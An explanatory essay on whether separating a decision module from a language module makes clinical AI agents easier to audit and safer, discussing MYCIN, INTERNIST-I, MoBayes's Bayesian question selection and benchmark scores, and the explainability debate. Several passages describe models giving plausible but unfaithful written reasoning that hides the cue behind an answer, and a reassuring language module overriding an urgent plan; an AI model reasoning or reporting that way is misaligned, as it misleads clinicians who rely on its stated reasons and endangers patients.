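# Separating reasoning from output in clinical AI agents: does it make them easier to inspect and safer?

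## What is opaque about a clinical AI agent, and what would be separated?

A large language model is a program that predicts the next word or fragment of a word in a text. It adds its prediction to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Developers fit billions of numerical parameters to very large collections of text, and the resulting models can answer medical questions, summarise records and converse with patients. An agent is a language model that works toward a goal over many steps. Agents have no standard design, but *From chat to act* (Madrid-García, Benavent and Merino-Barbancho, 2025) describes a common one: a model that chooses the next step, tools such as databases and calculators that the model can call, and an orchestration layer that stores the plan and a memory of the case. Clinical agents take histories, suggest diagnoses, draft treatment plans and follow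 patients over time.

In end-to-end generation, the simplest arrangement, one language model reads the conversation, decides what to ask or conclude, and writes the reply. A decoupled design splits this work between a decision module, which decides what to ask, conclude or recommend, and a language module, which reads the user's words or writes the reply. The decision module passes the language module a plan, which may be a next question, a treatment plan or a differential diagnosis (a ranked list of the diseases that could explain the symptoms).

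Advocates of decoupled designs expect them to be easier to inspect and safer. This expectation involves three separate outcomes. Reliability concerns whether the decisions are right, auditability whether someone can reconstruct and check them, and safety whether patients come to less harm. A design can achieve one of these without the others. A program that accurately records every step toward a wrong diagnosis is auditable but unreliable, and a program that is right for 95 patients in 100 is still dangerous if the other five are the emergencies.

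The example used throughout is a patient who types that they have had a fever since yesterday and that it hurts to breathe in. The cause could be influenza, pneumonia or a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lung. Most people recover from influenza at home, but an embolism can kill within hours. The agent has to decide what to ask next, or whether to stop and send the patient to hospital.

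### What a clinician cannot see

Suppose an agent that uses end-to-end generation replies that the symptoms sound like flu and recommends rest and fluids. A clinician who reviews the reply cannot see the computation that produced it. The model generated the reply through a long series of arithmetic operations on its parameters. No parameter is labelled "pneumonia", and even someone who could print every number in the model could not read a reason from them. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of medical language models, distinguishes the outcome of reasoning (the conclusion) from reasoning behaviour (the logic that led to it). According to the review, most work on these models examines only the outcome, typically by scoring answers to questions from medical licensing exams. Such a score would show whether the flu answer was right, but not how the model reached it.

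The clinician also cannot tell which facts of the case influenced the answer. If the reply mentions the fever but not the pain, the pain may or may not have had an influence. Many systems now produce a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that the model writes before its answer. This text often reads like a good clinical note, but the model generates it by the same word-by-word process as the answer. An explanation is plausible if a competent reader would find it convincing, and faithful if it correctly reports what caused the output. A model might give a plausible but unfaithful explanation by writing that the patient's age argues against a clot when the patient's use of the word "flu" had decided the answer.

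One way to find out is an ablation, an experiment that removes one component or piece of information and measures what changes. For example, a researcher can delete the sentence about pain and run the case again. If the reply stays the same, the pain probably did not matter much, even if the explanation cited it. This is not certain, because two facts can each be enough to produce the same reply, and then deleting either one changes nothing. Researchers also run ablations on whole systems by removing a module, rerunning the test cases and comparing the scores.

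A long run also hides where an error entered. An agent may query the record, summarise the result, consult a guideline, revise its list of diagnoses and only then write to the patient. If the summary left out last month's knee operation, a known risk for clots, every later step can be sensible and the advice still wrong. Dinc and Ardic (2026) argue in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* that failures of medical agents often arise in the workflow rather than in a single bad prediction, for example when an agent stops too early, uses a tool inappropriately or fails to report ambiguity. A reviewer needs a trace to find such a failure. A trace is the stored record of a case, with its inputs, plans, tool calls, intermediate text and outputs. Even a complete trace can mislead, because it includes any unfaithful chain of thought.

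### Inspectable programs that nobody could talk to

Medical programs once had nearly the opposite problem. MYCIN, built at Stanford in the 1970s to identify the bacteria behind severe infections and recommend antibiotics, held its medical knowledge as if-then rules. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* counts about 500 of them. Using one rule, MYCIN concluded with a strength of 0.6 that an organism was Bacteroides if it was rod-shaped, grew without oxygen and gave a negative result on a Gram stain (a standard laboratory dye test). The program worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying the organism. It looked up the rules that could achieve that goal and asked the physician for any missing fact that no rule could supply.

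The physician could also question MYCIN. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes a consultation in which the program asks whether an infection began in hospital. The physician types WHY, and MYCIN prints the rule it is trying to apply, with the conditions already met and the one still open. A second WHY moves up a level to the goal that the rule serves. Typing HOW with the number of a condition brings up the rule that established it, or a reminder that the physician supplied the fact in answer to question 11. These commands drew on a "history tree", which held one node for each goal and recorded which rules had succeeded, which had failed and why. This early trace was faithful because it recorded the rules that MYCIN had actually run.

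Even so, inspecting a system's rules did not always show the reasons behind them. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey (1982) reports that he tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules and was surprised by how little its explanations helped them. The program could display a rule linking steroid treatment to certain causes of meningitis, but it contained no explanation of why the link was true. It tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, so the reason it asked about alcoholism before steroids might simply be that rule 535 comes before rule 543.

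INTERNIST-I, a program from the University of Pittsburgh, covered all of internal medicine, using more than 500 disease profiles and a points system. It added 80 points to a disease's score for a finding that indicates that disease alone, and subtracted 30 if the patient lacked a finding that essentially every patient with the disease has. Anyone with the tables could redo the sum, but the sum did not give physicians an explanation they could use. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, counted an ability to explain its "thinking" among the things the program still needed before clinical use.

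The input held these programs back more. A MYCIN consultation required the user to type answers such as NEG and ROD to several dozen questions. INTERNIST-I accepted findings only from a fixed vocabulary, which lost some clinical details. Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference*, gives the example of a patient with appendicitis, whose pain starts around the navel, moves to the lower right within hours and is then followed by a fever. A patient with Crohn's disease might have had the lower-right pain and the fever for a long time and developed the pain around the navel last. Once coded, the two cases differed in a single entry, "abdomen pain acute" against "abdomen pain chronic". Miller and Masarie (1990), in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, partly blamed the early developers' ambitions for how little the programs spread.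 In the oracle model, the physician typed in the findings and waited for the program's answer.

Language models removed the coding, so a patient can now write "it hurts when I breathe in" and get a sensible follow-up question. They also removed the explicit rules, the scores and the history tree. With end-to-end generation, a single model handles the conversation, chooses the questions, makes the diagnosis and decides when to stop. Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues (2026) object in *MOBAYES* that these tasks have become entangled. They are promoting a rival design, but their description of the architecture is hard to dispute.

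Research on general-purpose agents, most of it unconnected to medicine, then made plans explicit again, as text that a developer could store, edit or hand to a different model. ReAct (2022) has the model alternate between writing a thought and taking an action, such as a search, whose result informs the next thought. Plan-and-Solve (2023) has the model write a plan and then carry it out. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (Vatsal, Dubey and Singh, 2026), a survey of 49 papers on medical agents, cites both methods as groundwork for the field. In each method, the same model normally wrote both the plan and the answer, so the two were not yet separate in the strong sense.

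### Three designs on a scale

The designs in use and under study differ in how much of the decision they leave to the model that writes the reply. In end-to-end generation, that model makes the whole decision.

Further along the scale, one language model reads the conversation and writes a plan, and a second model turns the plan into words for the patient. Madrid-García and colleagues outline a similar design for a hypothetical rheumatology clinic, where a coordinating agent splits the physician's request into subtasks and passes them to agents for clinical history, treatment planning, diagnostic support and scheduling. A reviewer can read the plan in such a system, but because a language model wrote it, the step from conversation to plan is as opaque as end-to-end generation.

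The strictest form of separation makes the decision module an explicit program and uses the language model only to translate into and out of structured data. In MoBayes, a system proposed by Kesmen and colleagues, the language model converts each of the patient's answers into a feature, a value and a degree of confidence. An ordinary program uses these to update a probability for every disease on its list, picks the next question, and determines when to stop. It can also abstain, declining to give a diagnosis and deferring to a clinician. The language model then puts the chosen question into words without receiving the probabilities. It gets only a signal of low, medium or high confidence, which adjusts its tone.

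Many systems fall between these points, and their labels don't reliably show where. Kesmen and colleagues list hybrids that use methods from probability theory but still rely on the language model for part of the decision, such as supplying the probabilities. Whether a system counts as an "agent" also depends on who defines the term. Vatsal and colleagues survey only systems in which the language model is the main controller, a definition that would exclude MoBayes.

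"Execution" can mean producing the words that the user reads or hears, or calling tools, such as querying a record, running a risk calculator or booking a scan. Papers on agents mostly use it to mean tool calls. Dinc and Ardic, for instance, treat planning and action as distinct components, count record queries and calculations as action, and want a clinician to approve any high-impact action. The separation discussed here is mainly between the decision and the words that communicate it. A system can separate its planning from its tool calls and still generate its answer end to end, with one model both deciding that the patient has influenza and telling them so.

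To measure what separation adds, researchers need a baseline in which the same language model, or a comparable one, works alone on the same cases. Without it, they can't tell whether a decoupled design scores well because of the separation or only because it contains a good model. Kesmen and colleagues prompt their baseline model to act as an emergency physician who asks one question at a time and finishes with either five ranked diagnoses or an abstention.

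### One turn, stored three ways

Return to the patient with the fever and the painful breathing, and suppose that each design responds with a question.

With end-to-end generation, the trace for this turn contains the patient's message, the reply (perhaps "How high is your temperature, and do you have a cough?"), and the chain of thought if the developer keeps it. The trace may not mention embolism, in which case a reviewer could not tell whether the model had considered and dismissed it or had never considered it.

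When one model plans for another, the planner reads the message and writes a plan, which the second model uses to write the reply. The plan might list pneumonia, influenza and pulmonary embolism in that order, note that embolism is the least likely and the most dangerous, and propose a question about recent surgery and swelling in one leg. If the reply asks only about surgery, a reviewer can see that it left out the swelling. The reviewer still can't tell why the planner put embolism last, beyond whatever reason it wrote down.

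Under strict separation, the trace records the patient's message, the coded findings (fever, yes; pain on breathing in, yes; each with a confidence), the probability of each of the three diseases before and after those findings, the question the program selected, and the wording the patient saw. A reviewer can redo the calculation and get the same numbers, but the numbers may not amount to a clinical reason. In a sample session that Kesmen and colleagues print, a patient reports chest pain, including pain that breathing makes worse, and the program's third question is about the colour of a rash. The program chose that question because it calculated that the answer would narrow the list of diseases the most.

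MoBayes also has the old problem with coded input. Kesmen and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot use evidence a patient volunteers outside the question asked. Suppose it asks our patient about a cough, and the patient says no but adds that one calf has been aching since a long flight. MoBayes would update its probabilities for the absent cough but not for the aching calf, which suggests a clot.

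## Why should separation make an agent easier to inspect?

Advocates of separation argue that a readable plan makes an agent easier to inspect, but they give different reasons and disagree about how much a language model should be allowed to decide.

Ross Harper is chief executive of Limbic, which sells AI for mental health care. In *Patient-Facing AI*, a February 2025 article for MedCity News, he argued that language models' replies are "inherently unexplainable", can be unpredictable and are often inaccurate, and that extra training and vague safeguards cannot fix this. He also rejects chatbots that send only scripted messages, which he considers safe mainly because they do so little. He proposes adding a second system to handle clinical reasoning alongside the language model. Developers would train it on healthcare data and explicitly build in established clinical protocols, and its decisions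 would be explainable and come with safety figures. Harper compares it to a clinical supervisor who watches every exchange in real time.

Harper has a commercial interest in this argument. Limbic's web page *Our Science* presents a reasoning system of this kind, the Limbic Layer, as the company's "proprietary technology", and outsiders can inspect a proprietary system only as far as its owner lets them. It is also unclear how readable the system's decisions are. According to the host of The Healthtech Podcast, Harper never lets a language model make a clinical decision, and Harper has likened the system that supports Limbic's diagnoses to "older-school machine learning". That might mean a short list of weighted symptoms, or something nearly as hard to read as a language model. Limbic has since run a randomized trial, which Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues (2026) report in *A Cognitive Layer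 Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*, but its main measure was the quality of the therapy, not how easy the system was to inspect.

Kesmen and colleagues, the academic group behind MoBayes, attribute the opacity of language models to their architecture and don't expect larger models or better prompts to fix it. A model that predicts the next word keeps no explicit record of each disease's probability, so an auditor can't inspect those probabilities and a developer can't use them to set a threshold for when the system should abstain. The group compares 25 diagnostic systems, five of which predate language models. Of the other 20, they count only their own as keeping the language model out of the diagnostic decision. Marcos, Tzavellos and Nanda (2026) propose a similar division for medical literature, in which a language model extracts evidence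 from research abstracts and a program with explicit rules reasons over it.

Hazem Zohny, of the Uehiro Oxford Institute, is willing to let a language model decide, provided that it writes down its reasons. His *Are ‘AI doctors’ becoming more transparent than human ones?* (April 2025) discusses AMIE, a Google system in which one agent talks to the patient and another works out the diagnosis and treatment. AMIE lacks what Zohny calls mechanistic transparency, because nobody can follow its internal arithmetic. It does have "reasoning transparency", because it sets out its steps and justifications in ordinary language. It also cites guidelines that a clinician can look up, as when it named the British guideline behind its advice on a suspected pheochromocytoma, a rare tumour of the adrenal gland. Zohny suggests that AMIE offers, in some ways, "a more legible and auditable form of care" than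 doctors do, since they often act on intuitions that they can't fully explain.

### Four links

If a clinician is to learn from the plan why an agent gave its advice, four things must all be true:

1. A readable plan exists before the reply.
2. The plan determines the reply.
3. The plan truthfully reports how the system reached its decision.
4. Someone can check the plan, and does.

All four requirements must hold at once. If each held in nine cases out of ten, independently of the others, all four would hold in only about two out of three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). The example of the patient with fever and painful breathing shows what goes wrong when any one of them fails.

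Suppose the agent tells the patient to rest and drink fluids, then writes a note for the file: "Pulmonary embolism considered, unlikely." A clinician could mistake this note for a record of the decision, but the model wrote it after giving the advice and might have written an equally sensible note to justify different advice. Writing a plan before the advice doesn't make the agent easier to inspect either if nobody can read the plan. For example, one module could steer another with a list of several thousand numbers, which would be no easier to inspect than the inside of a single model.

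Now suppose the plan is written before the reply and is a good one. Under the plan, the language module should ask about recent surgery and send the patient to hospital if there has been any. The patient mentions a knee operation. The language module, which its developers have tuned to sound reassuring, replies that the pain is worth a check-up if it hasn't gone by Monday. A reviewer who reads only the plans will find nothing wrong with this case. A plan determines the reply only if everything important in the plan reaches the patient and all the clinical advice in the reply comes from the plan. The second condition is hard to guarantee when the language module also reads the conversation, because it can then generate its own advice.

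A language module can accurately report what it receives, at least when the input is numerical. *Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology* (Ding, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that evaluates proposed radiotherapy treatments. Separate components score the radiation doses against those of earlier patients and check them against the limits in the treatment protocol, and a language model then writes up the results. The developers used data from 614 treatments, and in their end-to-end tests the write-ups agreed with the components' output every time. It is much harder to judge whether a kindly worded message to a worried patient has kept the urgency of the underlying plan than to check whether a dose figure matches its source.

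The plan can also be unfaithful even when it controls the reply. For example, the patient's word "flu" may lead the planner to put embolism last, while the plan gives the patient's age as the reason. A clinician checks the age, finds it correct and approves the advice. The explanation does harm here because it gives the clinician a false reason to stop looking. Zohny acknowledges this danger, citing research by the AI company Anthropic which suggests that a model's answer can depend on cues missing from its written reasoning. Zohny would therefore give more weight to AMIE's guideline citations than to its apparent deliberation. A citation lets a clinician check whether the advice agrees with accepted practice, even if the guideline had no part in producing it.

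Finally, suppose the plan is readable and truthful and fully determines the answer, but ranks embolism last because the planner was never given the information about the knee operation. A nurse with the patient's record open would spot the gap in a minute. But the agent answers within seconds, late in the evening, and nobody opens the trace until the patient is in intensive care. A law requiring the clinic to store the trace would not have helped this patient. Even a timely check can fail if the system's maker reveals only part of the plan, or if the person on duty doesn't know which risk factors to look for.

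Even an agent that meets all four conditions is only auditable, not necessarily reliable.

The three designs differ in how many of these conditions they guarantee by construction, that is, by how their parts fit together. Only evidence can show whether a design meets the other conditions.

| Condition | End-to-end generation | One model plans, another writes | Strict separation |
|---|---|---|---|
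| Readable plan before the reply | Not secured, though a chain of thought may serve as one | By construction | By construction |
| Plan determines the reply | Needs evidence | Needs evidence | By construction for what to ask or conclude; wording needs evidence |
| Plan reports the decision truthfully | Needs evidence | Needs evidence | By construction once the findings are coded; coding needs evidence |
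| Someone checks it | Needs evidence | Needs evidence | Needs evidence, though a reviewer can redo the calculation |

Splitting one language model into two ensures only that a plan exists, and a developer could get something similar by storing a single model's chain of thought. The split does add a natural stopping point, where a person or a program can examine the plan and hold it back before the patient receives anything.

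Strict separation guarantees much more, but parts of it still depend on a language model. MoBayes matches clear answers such as "yes" or "I don't think so" against fixed patterns and uses the language model to interpret ambiguous ones. For those, the trace shows which finding the model recorded but not why. The medical knowledge can also come from a language model. For one set of tests, Kesmen and colleagues calculated the probabilities by counting findings in about a million synthetic patient records, but for others they asked a language model to supply them. A reviewer could see and dispute the model's figure for how often an embolism causes fever, but could not find out where the model got it.

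A developer could ensure the wording follows the plan by having the program fill in fixed sentences, but that would bring back the scripted chatbot. Harper reports that users complain such chatbots feel generic and repetitive.

### Benefits that do not need a truthful plan

Some advantages of separation come from ordinary engineering, and they survive even if the planner's stated reasons are fiction.

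Developers can test the modules separately. They can give the decision module coded cases with known diagnoses and no conversation, then give the language module plans and compare each reply with its plan. With end-to-end generation, a model could get a diagnosis wrong because it misread the patient or because it misjudged the disease, and the score does not show which. Kesmen and colleagues ran their decision program with each of six inexpensive language models. The program's medical knowledge stayed the same, so differences in the scores point mainly to how well each model handled the language.

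A clinic can also replace the medical knowledge without changing the language model. A program that works with probabilities calculates the odds between two diseases by multiplying the odds before the examination by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely the findings are with one disease as with the other. Suppose a clinic sees ten cases of influenza for every case of pneumonia in winter, and our patient's findings are four times as likely with pneumonia. The odds are then 10 to 4 in favour of influenza. If the clinic sees only two cases of influenza per case of pneumonia in summer, the same findings give odds of 2 to 4, and pneumonia becomes likelier. The clinic only has to update how common each disease is. A language model stores such knowledge across its parameters, and Kesmen and colleagues warn that retraining can distort what it learned before.

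The drawback of a replaceable table is that it contains only the diseases someone has entered. If pulmonary embolism is missing, the program can never suggest it, whereas a language model working alone might. Letting the program decline to answer when no listed disease becomes probable enough partly guards against this. Replaceability also helps less when the decision module is itself a language model, because most of its medical knowledge is in its parameters. Its developers can swap the guidelines it looks up, but little else.

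Faults become easier to locate as well. If the patient with the knee operation went home with an undiagnosed clot, an investigator can compare what entered each module with what came out:

- If the patient mentioned the operation and the coded findings omit it, the language module misread the message.
- If the findings include it and the plan still puts embolism last, the fault lies in the decision module or its knowledge base.
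- If the plan recommends hospital and the reply recommends rest, the error arose in the wording.

These comparisons are possible even if the planner's stated reasons are not its real ones. But they require testing the modules together, because two modules can each pass their own tests and still use the same term differently. For example, the planner might output "moderate risk" for a patient who needs a scan today, while the language module presents "moderate" as reassuring.

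### Should medicine ask for results instead?

Some critics think that the demand for explanations is a mistake. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should care first about whether a system works, and only then about how. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and they still prescribe lithium as a mood stabiliser without being sure why it helps. A convincing theory can also mislead. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that this reasoning was wrong. If a readable system is less accurate than an opaque one, using it will mean missed diagnoses for some patients. London therefore called a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete reason to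 expect benefits that outweigh the risk (quoted in Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, 2023). *Ethics of AI in Medicine* makes a similar point using the example of a hammer, where we ask whether the person using it did a good job, not how it works.

In 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam criticised post-hoc explanations in medical AI, which a separate method constructs after a model has given its answer, for example by colouring the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the answer. Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025) recount two objections from critics in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*. The first is that such explanations only approximate what the model did, and the second is that knowing how a model reached an answer does not show that anyone should accept it. The first objection applies to a language model's written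 reasons if the model made them up to fit its answer, but not to the calculation in a strictly separated design, because that calculation is how the decision is made. The second applies to every design, including one whose calculations anyone can repeat.

Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI must be explainable and found no consensus and no trend over time. They largely side with those who doubt that it must be, arguing mathematically that because explainable programs are a subset of all possible programs, the best explainable program can at most equal the best program overall. This is true, but it concerns the best programs that could exist, and developers have to choose among the ones they have. Determining whether a particular decoupled design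 is less accurate than a particular language model requires comparing them on the same cases.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard reply to London that accuracy does not guarantee better health. Doctors may ignore a system they don't understand, or misapply its output, so a less accurate system that they can interpret might do patients more good. This is a sound objection to judging systems by their accuracy, but a weaker one to judging them by their results. London also asked for trials measuring outcomes that matter to patients, and such trials would already capture the effect of doctors ignoring the system. They could even show that explanations help. Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring cite a study in which radiologists' accuracy in identifying lung lesions was 4.7 percentage points higher when the AI also highlighted the image areas behind its answer. They acknowledge other studies in which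 explanations made people more inclined to defer to the machine.

London's view is harder to defend for rare cases. In a trial of 1,000 patients, five of whom have a pulmonary embolism, an agent that misses all five loses only half a percentage point of accuracy. Catching all five would not prove much either, since an agent that misses 45 per cent of embolisms would still catch all five about one time in twenty. A good overall result is therefore weak evidence that the agent handles such patients well, but a plan at least shows whether it considered an embolism.

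Patients may also differ from those in the trial. One author quoted by Blackman and Veerapen points out that doctors who prescribe lithium know the basis for their decision, and can decide against it if the trials included few people of the patient's age or ethnicity. Another describes an eye-disease detector that outperformed specialists during development but could not grade many images at a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting. Blackman and Veerapen answer that a clinician can compare a patient with the people in the training data without any explanation of the output. That works for age and ethnicity, which developers can report, but less well for a patient with a fever, a recent long flight and an aching calf, because nobody is likely to have published an accuracy figure for that combination.

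Another reply is that patients and doctors can't contest a decision without knowing what it was based on. *"Just" accuracy?* accepts London's point that much of medicine rests on incomplete knowledge, but argues that fairness demands explanations when AI helps to allocate scarce medical resources. Blackman and Veerapen respond that even if the system is opaque, the patient can appeal to the clinician who used it. Their answer requires such a clinician, and they find the case against autonomous opaque systems compelling. An agent that advises our patient late in the evening, with nobody reviewing its replies, is close to the kind of system they would discourage.

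Explanations also help people learn from errors. In a well-known case that both sides cite, a model learned from hospital records that pneumonia was less dangerous for patients with asthma. The pattern was real in those records because hospitals gave asthmatic patients intensive care. London answers, in a passage Blackman and Veerapen quote, that the model was right about risk under standard treatment, and that with fuller treatment data it would have learned how dangerous asthma is without intensive care. But a test on more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the misleading pattern. Someone who could read what the model had learned would have had a reason to question it before using the model to decide which patients could go home.

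A trace can also help after an agent has harmed someone. A register of outcomes would record only that the agent missed our patient's embolism. If the trace showed that a summary had omitted the knee operation, the developers could search other patients' traces for the same omission.

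## What happens when a separate program makes the clinical decision?

Strict separation could offer more than the other designs because the program that makes the decision also records exactly how it reached it. MoBayes, which Kesmen and colleagues released in April 2026, is a good test case because the group published its formulas, prompts and a long series of experiments. The division of labour is older than language models. According to *Reinventing Clinical Dialogue* (2025), a survey of the field, the earliest automated clinical dialogue systems were pipelines with separate parts for understanding the patient, tracking the state of the conversation and choosing the next step. MoBayes uses a language model at both ends of such a pipeline and probability theory in the middle.

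### From an answer to a probability

MoBayes starts with a prior for every disease on its list, which is the probability of the disease before the patient has reported anything. It also stores likelihoods, which give the share of patients with each disease who have a particular finding. Suppose the priors are 0.6 for influenza, 0.3 for pneumonia and 0.1 for pulmonary embolism. Suppose also that breathing in hurts for 5 per cent of patients with influenza, 40 per cent of those with pneumonia and 60 per cent of those with an embolism. (The running example uses invented numbers throughout.)

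When the system codes a patient's answer, it attaches one of five confidence labels, from "very likely" to "very unlikely". A fixed table converts the label into a weight *c* of 1, 0.8, 0.5, 0.25 or 0.05. A plain "yes" gets 1, while "I think so" or "maybe" gets 0.5. The weight represents how firmly the answer supports the finding, not how probable any disease is. The system uses labels because language models are better at ranking things than at estimating probabilities.

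The program then updates the probability of each disease *d* with Bayes' rule:

new P(d) = old P(d) × L(d) ÷ [sum of old P × L over all diseases]

L(d) = c × P(finding | d) + (1 − c) × 1

Here P(finding | d) is the stored likelihood. When *c* is 1, the second term of L(d) disappears and the formula is ordinary Bayes' rule. As *c* approaches 0, L(d) approaches 1 for every disease, so the answer's effect on the disease probabilities shrinks to nothing. Statisticians call this way of discounting doubtful observations soft evidence.

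If our patient clearly confirms the pain, the products are 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 for influenza, 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 for pneumonia and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for embolism. Dividing each by their sum, 0.21, gives the second row of this table. The other rows use the same symptom and likelihoods with a lower weight.

| | Influenza | Pneumonia | Pulmonary embolism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
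| Clear yes (c = 1) | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| "Likely" (c = 0.8) | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| "Uncertain" (c = 0.5) | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

Pneumonia leads if the system treats the answer as a clear yes, and influenza leads if it treats the answer as hesitant. The switch happens at a weight of about 0.77. Anyone can check the arithmetic in all three cases, but the arithmetic doesn't show whether "yeah, a bit, I think" should be weighted 0.5 or 0.8. The neutral value of 1 in the formula is also a design choice. Changing it to 0.5 would give the uncertain answer more influence, and the results would be 0.46, 0.38 and 0.15.

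Soft evidence discounts rare findings especially heavily. Suppose that 10 per cent of patients with an embolism cough up blood, against 1 per cent of those with influenza. A clear yes then multiplies the odds of embolism over influenza by ten. If the patient writes that there was "something pinkish on the tissue" and the system labels this "likely", with a weight of 0.8, the odds go up by a factor of only 1.35. The formula treats that weight as if the system would wrongly report the finding in a fifth of the patients who don't have it, and for a rare symptom those false reports would outnumber the true ones. This is reasonable if the error rate is one in five, but the weights come from a fixed table, not from measurements of how often the language model misreads each finding.

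### Choosing the next question, and stopping

To pick a question, the program measures how uncertain it is. The usual measure is entropy:

H = −[sum of P(d) × log₂ P(d) over all diseases]

Entropy is zero when one disease is certain and largest when all are equally probable. For every question it has not yet asked, the program works out how probable each answer is, what the disease probabilities would be after that answer, and how much entropy would remain. The expected information gain is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer:

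gain = H now − [sum of P(answer) × H after that answer]

After a clear yes about the pain, the entropy in our example is 1.38 bits. Suppose the program can ask about a cough, which 80 per cent of patients with influenza have, 90 per cent of those with pneumonia and 30 per cent of those with an embolism. The probability of a yes is 0.71, and that answer would change the probabilities of the three diseases to 0.16, 0.72 and 0.12. A no would change them to 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70. The average remaining entropy is 1.14 bits, so the gain is 0.24. The program could instead ask about recent surgery, which 2, 5 and 30 per cent of the three groups have had. Most patients would say no whatever disease they have, so this question would gain only 0.09 bits, and MoBayes would ask about the cough.

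A doctor might well ask about the surgery first, because missing a clot could kill the patient. The formula doesn't include that danger, so the gain would be the same if embolism were harmless and influenza deadly. A developer could add a weight for harm, but choosing it would be a clinical judgement that someone would have to make and defend.

The program also looks only one question ahead. In one experiment, Kesmen and colleagues added a bonus for questions that distinguish between the three leading diseases. The share of patients whose top-ranked diagnosis was correct rose from 76 to 88 per cent with a moderate bonus but fell to 72 per cent with a strong one. Each figure comes from 50 simulated patients, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

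The program commits to a diagnosis when the probability of the leading disease reaches a threshold and it has asked a minimum number of questions (12 in the experiments). If no disease reaches the threshold before the questions run out, it abstains. Suppose our patient has no cough, the questions have run out and the probability of an embolism is 0.70. With a threshold of 0.6 the program diagnoses an embolism, and with a threshold of 0.9 it abstains. A clinic can set the threshold and anyone can look it up, whereas the prompt for the language models that worked alone could only tell them to abstain if they were not confident. But MoBayes chooses only between a diagnosis and an abstention, and a patient with a 70 per cent chance of an embolism needs to go to hospital now either way.

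The minimum number of questions also limits the value of being able to replace the program's priors (the disease frequencies it starts from), which is one of the practical attractions of this design. Replacing the real frequencies of 49 diseases with equal ones left overall accuracy at 70 per cent, apparently because a dozen answers outweighed the priors. Accuracy rose from 62 to 77 per cent on the rarest third of diseases but fell from 76 to 65 per cent on the middle third.

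### How MoBayes scored

The group ran its experiments on three benchmarks. Two use DDXPlus, a collection of about 1.3 million synthetic patient records covering 49 diseases, and differ in the software that plays the patient. The third, AgentClinic-MedQA, is based on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. In all three, a language model receives a patient's profile and answers the system's questions as that patient. The main experiment compared MoBayes, running with small, inexpensive language models, to larger models that interviewed the same patients on their own. It used 50 patients per benchmark.

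The headline score combines two quantities. Selective accuracy is the share of correct diagnoses among the patients whom the system diagnosed, and coverage is the share of all patients whom it diagnosed. The score is their harmonic mean:

score = 2 × selective accuracy × coverage ÷ (selective accuracy + coverage)

| System | DDXPlus, PatientSim | DDXPlus, MEDDxAgent simulator | AgentClinic-MedQA |
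|---|---|---|---|
| MoBayes with GPT-5.4-nano | 88.0 | 89.2 | 86.8 |
| MoBayes with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 85.5 | 91.4 | 88.3 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 70.4 | 60.3 | 72.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 75.7 | 77.3 | 80.4 |

MoBayes with GPT-5.4-nano beat the full-size GPT-5.4 by 14 to 29 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro by 6 to 12. It cost about 1.4 US cents per DDXPlus patient, compared with roughly 20 and 25 cents for the two large models.

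With 50 patients, these scores are imprecise. In the first column, the 95 per cent confidence interval is 80 to 95 for MoBayes and 65 to 85 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In three of the group's own experiments, MoBayes, in what appears to be the same configuration, ranked the right disease first for 78, 76 and 70 per cent of DDXPlus patients. Its scores also depend on the language model it uses. With Llama-4-Scout as its language module, MoBayes scored 73.3 with PatientSim, below Gemini 3.1 Pro's 75.7. This is one of the exceptions to Kesmen and colleagues' claim that every version of MoBayes outscored every standalone model on DDXPlus.

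The combined score also penalises caution. In the second column, GPT-5.4 was right about 76 per cent of the patients it diagnosed, close to MoBayes's 83 per cent. Its score was 29 points lower mainly because it diagnosed only half of the patients, while MoBayes diagnosed 96 per cent. The simulator for this benchmark replies "I don't know" to anything outside the patient's profile, and the prompt instructed GPT-5.4 not to guess when it had insufficient evidence. A clinic might prefer a system that abstains in such cases. MoBayes was still better at diagnosis, ranking the right disease first for 80 per cent of all patients, compared with 58 per cent for GPT-5.4, including those on whom GPT-5.4 abstained.

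Tests with difficult patients showed the same pattern. When the simulated patients were distrustful and gave terse answers, GPT-5.4-nano working alone diagnosed only 36 per cent of them, while MoBayes diagnosed 96 per cent. Their accuracy on the patients they diagnosed was similar, at about 89 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano and 88 per cent for MoBayes. With confused patients, MoBayes was clearly more accurate, at 71 per cent against 50 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano.

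A larger comparison, with 100 patients per benchmark, tested MoBayes against other published methods, nearly all of them running on the same small model. MoBayes scored 90 on both versions of DDXPlus, where the best other methods scored 74 and 72. One of these was a prompt instructing the model to write out Bayesian reasoning, with explicit probabilities and updates. It scored 74 with one simulator and 45 with the other, which suggests that describing the calculation in words works much less well than performing it.

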